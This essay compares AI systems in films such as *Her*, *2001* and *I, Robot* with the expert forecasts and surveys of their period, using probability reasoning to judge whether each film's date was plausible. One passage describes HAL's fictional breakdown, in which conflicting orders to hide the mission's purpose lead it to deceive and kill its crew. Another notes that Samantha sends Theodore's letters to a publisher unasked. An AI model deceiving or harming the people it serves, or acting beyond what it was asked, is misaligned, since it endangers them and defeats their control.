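*Her* is set at a date that suits its story. In Uproxx's *K.K. Barrett on creating the world of 'Her' with Spike Jonze*, Barrett said the film takes place slightly in the future only because it needs an operating system that didn't yet exist. He and Jonze "studied the future a bit" without getting excited about it, and they weren't trying to tell anyone what would happen. Nine years later he told McCarty Carino and colleagues that they "didn't have to rely on futurists". The film was set far enough ahead for the operating system to exist, but close enough to the present for the audience to recognise Theodore's life.

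The plot of *The Terminator* also limits its dates. Sarah Connor has to be a young woman in the present, and her unborn son has to be old enough in the future to lead an army. The second film puts his birth in February 1985, which makes him 44 in 2029. A writer could hardly have set the future scenes in 2005, when he would have been 20, whatever computer scientists thought about the pace of AI.

Budgets probably influence filmmakers' choice of date too, because a distant future needs more sets. *The Terminator* cost about $6.4 million and is set mostly in the Los Angeles of 1984. *Ex Machina* cost $15 million and takes place almost entirely in one house. Jonze had $23 million for *Her* and filmed some of his future city among the existing towers of Shanghai, where pedestrian bridges kept the actors away from cars that might have looked out of date. These films therefore don't show that their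 makers expected intelligent machines especially soon.

Writers may choose a year because the number appeals to them. The year 2001 began a new millennium, and 2026 is a century after *Metropolis* was filmed. They may also choose a date only to keep the story in the future. Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), the basis for *Blade Runner*, was originally set in 1992. Later editions moved it to 2021 without changing the plot.

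Alex Garland, who wrote and directed *Ex Machina*, described its setting as ten minutes from now. He meant that if a company like Google announced a machine like the one in the film, people would be surprised, but not very much. Of the filmmakers' own dates discussed here, this is the closest to a real judgement about technology, though it names no year.

### What Minsky told Kubrick

Of the eight films, *2001* has the best claim to expert backing. Kubrick sought technical advice from more than fifty organisations. According to Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, he and Clarke consulted scientists at NASA, in universities and in industry so that even small details, such as the flight attendants' grip shoes, would be believable extensions of 1960s technology. For computers, Kubrick consulted I. J. Good, who had already made forecasts about intelligent machines. His main adviser on AI was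 Marvin Minsky of MIT.

David Stork, a computer vision specialist who later interviewed Minsky, says Kubrick asked what computers would be like 33 years in the future. Stork thinks only Kubrick and Clarke influenced the film's vision of computing more than Minsky did. Minsky's own account is more modest than Stork's, which makes HAL sound like Minsky's forecast.

In a recorded interview on the website Web of Stories, Minsky says Kubrick wouldn't tell him the plot. Minsky knew little about HAL except that the film would include an intelligent machine, so he can't have approved HAL's range of abilities or the date HAL begins work.

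The Museum of the Moving Image's *Marvin Minsky and HAL 9000* mentions Minsky's ideas about what a computer able to speak intelligently would look like. In an interview with Stork, Minsky recalled seeing an early set for HAL covered in coloured labels. He told Kubrick it was beautiful, but a real machine would consist of many small, plain boxes, since the computer could identify its parts by sending signals to them. Kubrick had the set rebuilt. Near the end of the film, Bowman shuts HAL down by pulling out rows of nearly identical modules.

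In another part of the recording, *Advising Stanley Kubrick on "2001"*, Minsky also recalls making a forecast. He says he expected the computers of 2001 to speak clearly, but added, "I doubt that they'll understand what they're saying very well." He considers that forecast correct. If he remembers the conversation accurately, Kubrick put HAL in the film even though his main AI adviser expected a much less capable machine.

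Minsky may have misremembered. He told the story long after everyone knew how computers had turned out in 2001, and people often remember their old predictions as better than they were. The story also fits badly with his optimism in 1967, when he expected the problem of AI to be solved within a generation. Whichever version is right, no one has produced evidence that he recommended 1992.

### The marks HAL received in 1997

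In 1997, the year HAL begins work in the novel, Stork published *HAL's Legacy*, a collection in which specialists compared HAL with real computers. Most chapters cover a single ability. Murray Campbell, who helped build IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, wrote about chess; Joseph Olive of Bell Labs, about artificial speech; and Douglas Lenat, whose team was entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand, about common sense. Other chapters cover vision, lip-reading, planning and emotion.

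Five years after HAL's date in the film, the claim as a whole was false, but parts of it were true. Computers had caught up with HAL, or were about to, in narrow tasks with clear rules, especially chess. They could produce speech that people understood, though it sounded much less natural than Douglas Rain, the actor who voiced HAL. They were far behind in understanding language, interpreting ordinary scenes and using common sense.

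According to a Computer History Museum announcement for a screening of Stork's later documentary on the same subject, the contributors went beyond a scorecard and explained why each technology had developed as it did. These explanations matter because a machine can reach a milestone in an unexpected way. Campbell pointed out that HAL plays chess rather like a person, choosing moves to suit its opponent, while Deep Blue examined enormous numbers of positions. Deep Blue's method worked very well for chess but couldn't help a computer follow a conversation.

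*HAL's Legacy* is still a good model for testing a film's machine because it replaces an argument about whether HAL is "intelligent" with a list of abilities that people can check. One drawback is that the list separates abilities that HAL combines. Eight programs that each match HAL at one ability would not together make a computer that notices two astronauts whispering, reads their lips, works out that they plan to disconnect it and acts first.

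### How much evidence a film's date provides

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a machine like Sonny will exist by 2035, and then learns that *I, Robot* has one in that year. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which they should change their mind:

new odds = old odds × P(film uses 2035, if the machine comes by then) / P(film uses 2035, if it doesn't).

A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. If the writers chose 2035 because it was about a generation away, they would have been just as likely to choose it whether or not the machine was coming. The ratio of those two probabilities is then 1, and the chance stays at 20%. If the writers had taken some good advice and the ratio was 1.2, the chance would rise to 23%. A ratio of 2 would raise it to 33%, but a writer would need real inside knowledge to justify that ratio.

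Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, set out the broader argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He noticed that discussions of advanced AI tend to begin with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if the films were past cases to learn from. But James Cameron made up the events he set in 1997, and he ordered them in the way he thought would hold an audience.

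Yudkowsky argues that a film affects people's thinking even when they know it is fiction. It brings to mind one possibility out of a huge number, and they then debate whether the future will resemble it. Even someone who answers "no, it will be less violent than that" has started from the film and adjusted. Similarly, a person who has just heard "2029" may give a forecast closer to 2029 than they otherwise would, even if they don't believe the film.

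Some futures also make better stories than others. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom's observation that films hardly ever show humanity dying out suddenly and without warning, because there would be little to watch. Similarly, few people would pay to see a film in which engineers spend forty years failing to build an intelligent machine. Viewers therefore see many futures in which the machine arrives and few in which it is late, and they would even if most writers expected it to be late.

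In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), Dejan Grba agrees with Yudkowsky that fictional AI can be useful for thought experiments but not for valid foresight, because it is drama made for popular entertainment. The agreement is striking because most of the paper attacks research on AI extinction risk, the field in which Yudkowsky made his name. The verdict may be a little harsh on *2001*, whose makers consulted experts about many details, but no one has shown that HAL's date was one of them.

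### Why a detailed story seems likely

A film also has to supply details that a forecaster would leave open. Each one makes the story easier to picture but less probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how easily people get this wrong in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a fictional woman, Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination, and asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

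This mistake is called the conjunction effect or conjunction fallacy, and forecasters make it too. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked professional analysts at a forecasting conference about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and their typical answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then completely suspend relations. Their typical answer was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though an invasion is only one of the ways a suspension could come about. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by giving a reason for it.

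For any chain of events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

In *Her*, someone has built a machine with Samantha's abilities by the story date, it is on sale to ordinary people, and the machines later decide to leave. If we assume, for illustration, that each of these is 50% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. Even very likely details lower the probability, since ten of them at 90% each leave a chance of about 35%.

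This is the main reason for separating the machine from the rest of the film. A viewer who finds *Her* convincing may give the whole story a probability that is justified only for its first step. It is also common to make the opposite mistake. A viewer who finds the ending absurd may dismiss the date too, though A has a 50% chance in this example whatever the machines do afterwards. The real future will also be full of details, so an accurate description of it written in advance would seem just as improbable.

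Films celebrated for getting the date right need similar care, because they may have been lucky. If twenty films each have an independent 5% chance of naming roughly the right year for their machines, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. People will then write articles about that film and forget the other nineteen. An apparent hit was even more likely for *Her*, because the film gives no date. Viewers could choose a year themselves, and 2025 may have become popular partly because talking AI systems were arriving at about that time.

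### What films can offer apart from dates

Films can still be useful to a forecaster. A survey only collects answers to the questions someone thought to ask, and asking when machines will do every task better than people won't reveal what life with those machines might be like. To fill two hours, a screenwriter must imagine particular people using a particular machine, and may think of a possibility that nobody has put in a survey.

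HAL's breakdown is a good example. In the novel, HAL has a general duty to report information accurately and orders to hide the mission's purpose from the two astronauts who are awake. It can't do both, but with the crew dead it would have no one to lie to. The idea that a capable machine might become dangerous because its instructions conflict would be just as useful if the story were set in 1980 or 2200. *Her* suggests that one system might carry on thousands of close relationships at once, and that each person might assume they were the only one.

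In *Untold AI* (2018), Chris Noessel, a designer who writes about the technology in science fiction, tried to measure how well films do at this. He surveyed films and television series with AI in them from 1927 to 2018 and wrote down what each one suggests about AI, such as "AI will be a tool for evil". He called these takeaways. He then listed the recommendations in manifestos about how people should develop and govern AI, including Google's AI principles, and called these imperatives. Finally, he looked for matches between the two lists.

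Many takeaways matched an imperative, and Noessel labels those that didn't "pure fiction". He also found 29 imperatives that no film or series in the survey had dealt with. Films therefore raise some of the issues that concern researchers and policy bodies, but a person who learned about AI only from films and series would miss many of them.

Noessel also ranked the titles. He gave each one a point for every match, subtracted five for every distracting myth, and multiplied the total by the title's approval rating among critics. The series *Person of Interest* came first. Four of the films in the table above reached the top ten: *2001* in fourth place, *Ex Machina* sixth, *The Terminator* eighth and *Metropolis* ninth.

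The ranking depends heavily on this formula. A film with six matches, one myth and a 90% rating scores 0.9, while one with two matches, no myths and a 60% rating scores 1.2. Noessel discloses that he helped write one of the manifestos, the Juvet Agenda, which had more connections to films than any other. The list of missing imperatives is more informative than the ranking because it doesn't depend on points or reviews, but it still depends on one person's judgement of what counts as a match.

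Noessel describes the top ten films as sticking to the science, which could mislead someone interested in dates because his study compares only worries. A film can reflect a researcher's worries and still be wrong by a century about when they will matter. *Metropolis* made the list for showing how the rich could use a machine against the poor and how dangerous a machine that passes for human could be, and neither point depends on the film's 2026 setting.

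### Films that shape the machines

Comparing a film with what happened later is harder because many of the people who build AI have seen the film. Stephen Wolfram, a computer scientist who saw *2001* as a child, says in *'2001 A Space Odyssey' 50 Years On*, an interview with Space.com, that HAL was for a long time "the legendary version of what you were trying to build in AI". In *Learning about the Future from 2001*, an essay for the same anniversary, Wolfram (2018) adds that people influenced by the film built some of the technology we now compare with it. His question-answering system, Wolfram|Alpha, included a small tribute to *2001* in its error message.

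*Her* had a more public effect. In May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated a version of GPT-4o that could hold a spoken conversation, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "her". Scarlett Johansson, who plays Samantha, objected that one of the system's voices sounded like her own, and OpenAI withdrew that voice. The resemblance may not be proof of Jonze's foresight, because Altman evidently had the film in mind.

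Grba describes science fiction and technology as influencing each other. Engineers take ideas from novels and films, some universities use science fiction to teach AI, and the resulting products and promises inspire more fiction. He worries that this makes certain ideas seem natural, whether or not they are sound, and crowds out alternatives. The talking assistant with a name and a personality may be one such idea. Films need a character for the actor to speak to, but a machine can be useful without a voice.

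This influence matters more for a machine's form than for its date. Builders can give a machine a calm voice because HAL had one, but decades of admiring HAL didn't enable them to build a computer that understood speech by 1992 or 2001. So a product that looks or sounds like a film's machine is weak evidence that the film-makers predicted the future well. Checking whether a machine with certain abilities existed by a certain year is still a fair test.

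A film and a forecast may agree because one influenced the other. I. J. Good advised Kubrick, and Good's 1970 forecast centred on 1994, close to HAL's 1992. If his views influenced the film, treating the two dates as separate opinions counts his twice. Films can also influence forecasts, since researchers who answer surveys may have grown up with HAL and Skynet. It therefore makes sense to test a film's date against forecasts, but not to include it when averaging them.

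## Testing film dates against the forecasts

A viewer can test a film's date once the claim names a year and a list of abilities. The first step is to find the closest forecast question for each ability. No question describes Samantha or Sonny exactly, so the viewer also needs to judge whether the forecast event is harder or easier than what the film's machine does. The forecast for a harder event gives a minimum probability for the machine, and the forecast for an easier one gives a maximum.

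A test of a film's date should use two estimates of the probability of human-level AI by that year, one from forecasts made near the film's release and one from forecasts made in 2026. The first shows whether the date was plausible when the film came out, and the second shows whether it still is. Each estimate should be a range because forecasts usually disagree. If the year has already passed, the test should compare the film's AI with existing systems instead of using the 2026 forecasts, and score each ability separately.

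Surveys publish only a few points on each curve, and a film's year usually falls between two of them. The simplest way to fill the gap is a straight line:

F(t) = F₁ + (F₂ − F₁) × (t − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁),

where F₁ and F₂ are the published probabilities for the years t₁ and t₂.

### Samantha by 2025

*Her* premiered in October 2013, a few months after Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom finished polling four groups of experts. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that the combined groups gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. A straight line between those points gives about 17% by 2025 (10% + 40% × 3/18). The same calculation for each group gives 12% to 17%, with the hundred most-cited authors lowest. Since a straight line is a crude estimate, 10–20% is a fair range.

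By the 10% standard, 2025 was a plausible date in 2013. But the same experts thought the machine was about five times as likely to arrive after 2025, or never, as to arrive by then.

The forecasters were estimating when a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Such a machine would be harder to build than Samantha in one way, because many professions involve manual work, but easier in another, because she soon does better than a typical person. A machine that could pass a Turing test would be closer to what Theodore buys. Müller and Bostrom cite a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, in which the estimated year for a 50% chance of a machine passing the test was 2040.

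All this assumes that the story is set in 2025, a date that viewers supplied. If it is set in 2043, the latest year that fits the first critics' guesses, the 2012–13 poll gives 53%. Current forecasts for 2043 give about 27% for AGI as LEAP defines it and a little over 75% for Metaculus's first general AI. LEAP's figure is lower than the 2012–13 poll's, even though AI has improved enormously since then, probably because LEAP's definition is so demanding.

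In his film review *Our personal AI companions of the future* (2013), the futurist Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast about Samantha, predicting that an AI like her would arrive in 2029. He thought some of the film's other inventions would arrive around 2020, including a pin-sized camera and a video-game character that insults the player. The review is dated 1 January 2013, before the film came out, but he probably wrote it in early 2014, because TheWrap's news report on it, *‘Her’-Style A.I. Girlfriend Could Be Available in 15 Years, Famed Inventor Says* (2014), mentions the film's Oscar nominations.

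Kurzweil also thought the film underestimated the technology in one respect. Much of its drama depends on Samantha having no body, but he considered it technically trivial to give her a visible one through displays worn on the eye.

However, Kurzweil thought Samantha developed too fast. By the end of the film, after about a year, she is talking to thousands of people at once and has moved beyond human thought. Kurzweil expected human-level AI to double in capability each year, so a thousandfold improvement would take about ten years. The simultaneous conversations are much easier to explain than the rest of her development, because a company can run many copies of one program if it has enough computers, as chatbot companies already do.

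Müller and Bostrom's experts also doubted such speed. They gave a median 10% chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence existing, and 75% within thirty. Multiplying 17% by 10% gives a chance of slightly under 2% that a human-level machine would exist by 2025 and become superhuman within two years, though multiplying medians is only approximate, as with LEAP. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked a similar question and found 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. A machine like Samantha at the start of the film was therefore plausible for 2025, but the chance of it becoming what she is at the end was close to negligible.

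### Samantha's abilities in late 2026

| Ability | What exists | Kind of evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken conversation | Commercial assistants that talk in a natural voice | Anyone can try them | Met for ordinary talk |
| Memory | Assistants that keep notes on a user and search old conversations | Anyone can try them, but not over a long relationship | Partly met |
| Unsupervised work | Agents that usually finish well-defined software tasks of a few hours | Measured | Partly met |
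| Attachment formed by users | A minority of adults who use AI for companionship | Measured by self-report | Met |
| Self-improvement | AI that does part of the research on its successors | Measured in part; the meaning is disputed | Not met |
| Consciousness | Unknown | No accepted measure | No score |

Spoken conversation is the film's clearest success, since OpenAI demonstrated it in May 2024, by the date usually given for the film's setting. A system might still fail a two-hour test with judges trying to expose it, but Theodore never gives Samantha such a test. She only has to be good company because he knows from the start that she is software.

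Memory is harder to score. Samantha knows what is in Theodore's files and what he told her weeks ago, and current assistants can look up much of that. She also seems to understand him better as the months pass. A current system that can retrieve facts may not be able to keep improving its understanding of someone for a year, and none of the forecast questions above comes close to testing that.

Her work consists of sorting Theodore's mail and, without being asked, sending his best letters to a publisher. Current systems can easily sort mail. The best measurements of longer work come from software. METR estimated in May 2026 that a model succeeded at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a model would reach the same success rate on eight-hour tasks. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters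 and 2037 among the public. A book proposal may take less than eight hours to prepare, but it is harder to check than a program, and an email sent to a publisher in someone else's name is hard to take back.

Attachment can be measured because it concerns people's behaviour, whatever the machine is like inside. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising LEAP's first surveys, gives a baseline of 6% of adults using AI for companionship, which the experts expected to rise to 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* specifies daily companionship, which is a fairly high bar but still far from falling in love.

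This ability is also the weakest indicator of how advanced a machine is. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, described a Dutch experiment with a robot cat that begged people not to switch it off. According to Gartner's *Could "Her" Happen?* (2014), people took nearly three times as long to switch it off when it seemed intelligent and agreeable. A robot cat can evidently evoke some attachment, so Theodore's love is weak evidence of Samantha's intelligence.

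The measured part of AI self-improvement is AI-led research. By Anthropic's own index, its models led 26% of the company's research under supervision in August 2026. Researchers disagree about what to call this. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 26.2% said that AI able to improve itself with little human help already exists, 21.4% expected it within two years, and 35% thought it would take three to 25 years. In the film, Samantha changes while she talks to Theodore, apparently without an engineer's involvement. Companies currently train a new model and then release it, so the film's version of self-improvement does not yet exist, even if a weaker version does.

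The score for a film's date should not depend on whether the film's machine is conscious. In Rolling Stone India's *Can ‘Her’ Happen?*, the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier argued that there will never be a reliable "consciousness meter", so people will have to decide whether to believe in machine consciousness. He would rather not believe in it. Fenn also asked how anyone could tell whether a machine is conscious. The definitions of HLMI, FAOL and AGI avoid this problem because they describe only what a machine can do.

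No machine had all of Samantha's abilities in 2025, and none has them in late 2026. The film was fairly accurate about the two abilities that Theodore notices first, holding a conversation and making him feel attached to her.

### Sonny by 2035

*I, Robot*, released in 2004, is set in 2035, which is still in the future. The poll closest to its release took place in 2006 at AI@50, a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the meeting that founded AI research. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results. Of 123 participants, 9 expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence within 25 years, 14 expected it in 26 to 50 years, 50 expected it to take longer, and 50 said it would never happen. Linear interpolation between those answers puts about 9% of participants at 2035 or earlier. This is a share of people, not a probability, but it suggests that most researchers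 of the time would have found the film's date far too early.

The 2023 ESPAI survey gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Those two points nearly fit a curve with a constant yearly chance:

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/h),

where *t* is the number of years since the survey and *h* is the half-life, the time it takes for the chance that HLMI has still not arrived to halve. With *h* at 24 years, the curve gives 11% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The chance in any one year, if HLMI hasn't arrived before, is a little under 3%. For 2035, the result is 1 − 2^(−12/24), or about 29%.

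The survey did not ask about 2035, so that 29% is an interpolation. A third point gives the formula some support, because Adamczewski found that the combined curve reached 20% in 2031, and the formula gives 21% for that year. A straight line between the 10% and 50% years gives 26% for 2035, so the choice of method matters little for that date. It matters a lot for later dates, since the formula gives 92% by 2110, when the survey's own curve had reached only 80%.

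The same approach gives rough figures for other forecasts:

| Forecast | Does it include physical work? | Chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2023 survey | Yes | 26–29% |
| HLMI, 2024 survey | Yes | About 35% |
| FAOL, 2023 and 2024 surveys | Yes | 9–10% |
| AGI, LEAP, spring 2026 | No | 10–14% |
| First general AI, Metaculus | A little: it must assemble a model car | Almost 60% |

The 2024 figures are the least certain because Portfolio gives only the 50% years, 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, and each curve is assumed to have the same shape as in 2023. The LEAP range depends on how slowly the curve rises before its first published point, in 2039. The Metaculus figure combines the July 2026 median with the upper part of the August 2025 curve.

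The 26–35% chance of HLMI is neither a clear minimum nor a clear maximum for the chance of a robot like Sonny. HLMI is harder to achieve in that it includes surgery and proving theorems, which no one in the film asks Sonny to do. But it is easier in that separate machines could share the tasks, while Sonny has to argue, keep a secret and climb down a building himself.

Trend models give higher figures, but only for cognitive abilities. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave an 80% chance of an automated coder by January 2035. In November, the project gave a 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, if no one deliberately slows development. Older models gave much later dates. Grace and colleagues list medians of 2052 for biological anchors, 2064 for a model based on copying the brain into a computer, and later than 3000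 for a model that counts the insights still needed.

### Adding the body

For a forecast that leaves out physical work, the chance of Sonny is

P(mind by 2035) × P(capable body by 2035, given the mind).

If the second factor is, for illustration, 50%, LEAP's 10–14% falls to 5–7%. The AI Futures range falls to about 18–33%, which is a minimum because it covers only the years before 2028. The two factors are connected, because AI that outperforms every robotics engineer would presumably speed up robotics. Someone who accepts the early dates for the mind should therefore also give the body a higher chance.

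Direct evidence about household robots is mixed. The robots in *I, Robot* run errands across Chicago and cook. Rivière and Denain found in February 2026 that delivery robots already crossed cities commercially, but no robot had attempted a complete recipe such as pasta or a salad. Folding laundry and tidying were closest to use at home, since one company's models could do both in unfamiliar houses. Slowness matters less at home than in a factory, because a robot can work while its owner is out, but reliability matters more. The same company's robots succeeded about half the time on a set of difficult tasks that included unlocking a door with a key.

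Forecasters are fairly optimistic about price. By July 2026, 112 people had answered Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new*, and together they gave a 74% chance that such a robot, able to learn tasks from video, will cost less than $20,000. Rivière and Denain think a robot at about that price would find a large market if it did laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability. But the Metaculus question is mainly about price and the ability to learn, so a robot could qualify without being that reliable at housework.

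Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave robots at least a 50% chance of being able to fold laundry by 2033, and gave a later date for wiring a house. The Star's *Robots could soon be able to take care of these household tasks* (2023) reports that experts thought robots could do 39% of domestic tasks by 2033, averaged over 17 chores. The figure was 59% for grocery shopping, 47% for washing up, 46% for cooking and 43% for laundry. The article treats the figure for each chore as the percentage of experts who thought robots could do it, but it may be the percentage of the chore that a robot could do. In either case, the figures don't measure the chance that one machine will do all the housework.

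People who build humanoid robots are often more cautious. Fortune (2025) reported that scepticism was high even at a humanoid-robot conference in December. Cosima du Pasquier, whose company gives robots a sense of touch, said the field "has a very, very big hill to climb".

The film also shows these robots all over the city, which would require mass production. Software can reach millions of people within days, but Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up* that each robot has to be built from real parts, so production would lag even if abilities improved overnight. Suppose makers produce 100,000 robots in 2027 and double their output every year. They would have made enough for a third of America's roughly 130 million households during 2035, after eight doublings in a row and with every robot going to an American home. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that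 earlier technologies, such as domestic electricity and container shipping, took more than fifty years of large-scale use to reshape the economy.

A single robot like Sonny therefore has a roughly 5% to 35% chance of existing in a laboratory by 2035, or more for someone who trusts the most aggressive trend models. The date is plausible on most forecasts, although only Metaculus and the trend models make it close to likely. A Chicago full of robots by then is less likely on every forecast, because the same inventions would have to arrive several years earlier.

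### HAL, more than thirty years late

HAL's date was plausible when the film came out. In a 1972 poll of British and American computer scientists, a minority expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, or by 1992, the year HAL becomes operational in the film. Müller and Bostrom put that minority at 18%, while Muehlhauser gives 27%. The figures in Müller and Bostrom's table add up to only 62, so they may be numbers of people rather than percentages, which would explain most of the difference.

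One of HAL's abilities, playing chess, arrived on time. He beats an astronaut in the film, and by 1992 programs could beat almost any amateur. People often date this ability to 1997, when a computer defeated the world champion, but that is a harder test than HAL faces in the film. Dictation software that could follow continuous speech went on sale in 1997. In 2016, a program from Oxford and Google DeepMind read lips in television footage better than a professional lip-reader. Natural spoken conversation on almost any subject took until about 2024, 32 years after HAL's 1992 date.

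AI still cannot do HAL's whole job, which is to run a spacecraft for months, look after three hibernating crew members, and handle whatever goes wrong. Current agents are unreliable on much shorter tasks, and no one has trusted one with a crew's lives for the length of a voyage.

### When experts date films

Journalists and companies often ask experts when the AI in a film will become real. The answers differ by centuries, and few of the experts explain how they reached them.

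| Expert | Machine | Date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, futurist | Samantha | 2029 | Exponential growth; no calculation in the review |
| Peter Scott, writer on AI | Samantha | 2030 | The hardware exists; no method for the year |
| Peter Scott | Ava in *Ex Machina* | 2100 | A lifelike face needs technology that doesn't exist |
| Peter Scott | Replicants in *Blade Runner* | 2300 | They need a complete human body |
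| Douglas Rushkoff, writer on technology | Machines like Samantha | Hundreds of years away | Customers disliked foreign call centres |
| Sergio Suarez Jr., head of an AI company | Samantha | Our grandchildren's time | Computing power; he expects quantum computers to help |

Scott graded films for the British communications company Plusnet in about 2019, according to IoT For All's *Envisioning the Future*. His order makes sense because each machine needs more of a body than the one before, but his reasons don't support the specific years he gives. He says that software breakthroughs "do not happen on predictable schedules", yet gives 2030 for a machine that depends on several. He dates Ava to 2100 mostly because of the time needed to develop her skin, muscles and tongue, so that date is hardly a forecast about AI.

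The article also says that *Her* is believed to take place in 2020. On Müller and Bostrom's curve, the probability of human-level AI by 2020 is just under the 10% needed to pass, while 2025 passes. The result for a film with no stated date can therefore depend on whose estimate of the date is used.

Readers can check an expert's reasons for a forecast long before the predicted date arrives. Rushkoff argued in Rolling Stone India that if educated Indian call-centre staff couldn't satisfy American customers, a machine wouldn't manage it for centuries. Millions of people now choose to talk to machines, and accents had little to do with it. In Yarlagadda's *The smartest sci-fi movie on Netflix reveals a dark truth*, Suarez called quantum computing "the real big game-changer" and said AI might surpass people in about 100 years. Conversational AI became fluent on ordinary chips rather than quantum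 computers, but Suarez was right to expect that people would start forming relationships with AI within a decade.

Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 has held up better so far, but it has not come true. His record is also a reason for caution, because his predictions for 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as they were right.

### Ways to get the comparison wrong

Scott's films and the eight in the earlier table are all famous, and a film is more likely to stay famous if it seemed to come true. Even so, the firm dates that have passed were poor forecasts. HAL was due by 1992, Skynet in 1997 and Roy Batty in 2016, and none arrived. A fairer test would choose films by a rule set before anyone looks at the results, such as taking every film from one decade that states a year for its machine.

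People can also change the definition once they know the result. If "Samantha" means only "a friendly voice that some people get attached to", *Her* scores two out of two, rather than the two out of five it scores on the list above, with two abilities partly met and consciousness left out. The definition can also become stricter, as it did when the test of HAL's chess changed from beating astronauts to beating champions. Writing down the abilities before looking at current products prevents both kinds of change.

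Another easy mistake is to read statements about what might happen, such as "could be available in 15 years" or "39% of tasks could be performed", as predictions. Stating the probability as a number reduces the confusion. If experts give each of twelve film dates a 17% chance, they should expect about two to come true. Whether Samantha arrived on time therefore can't show that the experts of 2013 were wrong or that Jonze knew more than they did.

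A program can talk like a film's AI without matching its abilities, and overlooking this is the most tempting mistake. In February 2014, Fenn said that many of Samantha's capabilities were "already here", including speech recognition and some conversation. She gave the example of Cleverbot, a program that learned its replies from chats with people, and recommended a video of two Cleverbots talking to each other. They sounded a little like people, but neither could have read Theodore's mail, picked out his best letters and found them a publisher. Eight years passed before ChatGPT made even conversation convincing to most users.

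A natural voice can lead people into the same error today. It makes a system seem closer to Samantha without improving its work. A silent program that handled a year of correspondence would match more of what she does. Lanier suggested that Samantha might be a fraud, with an actress reading the lines for a gang of criminals. Theodore would have had trouble detecting the fraud from her voice, so a fair comparison has to look at the work a system does.
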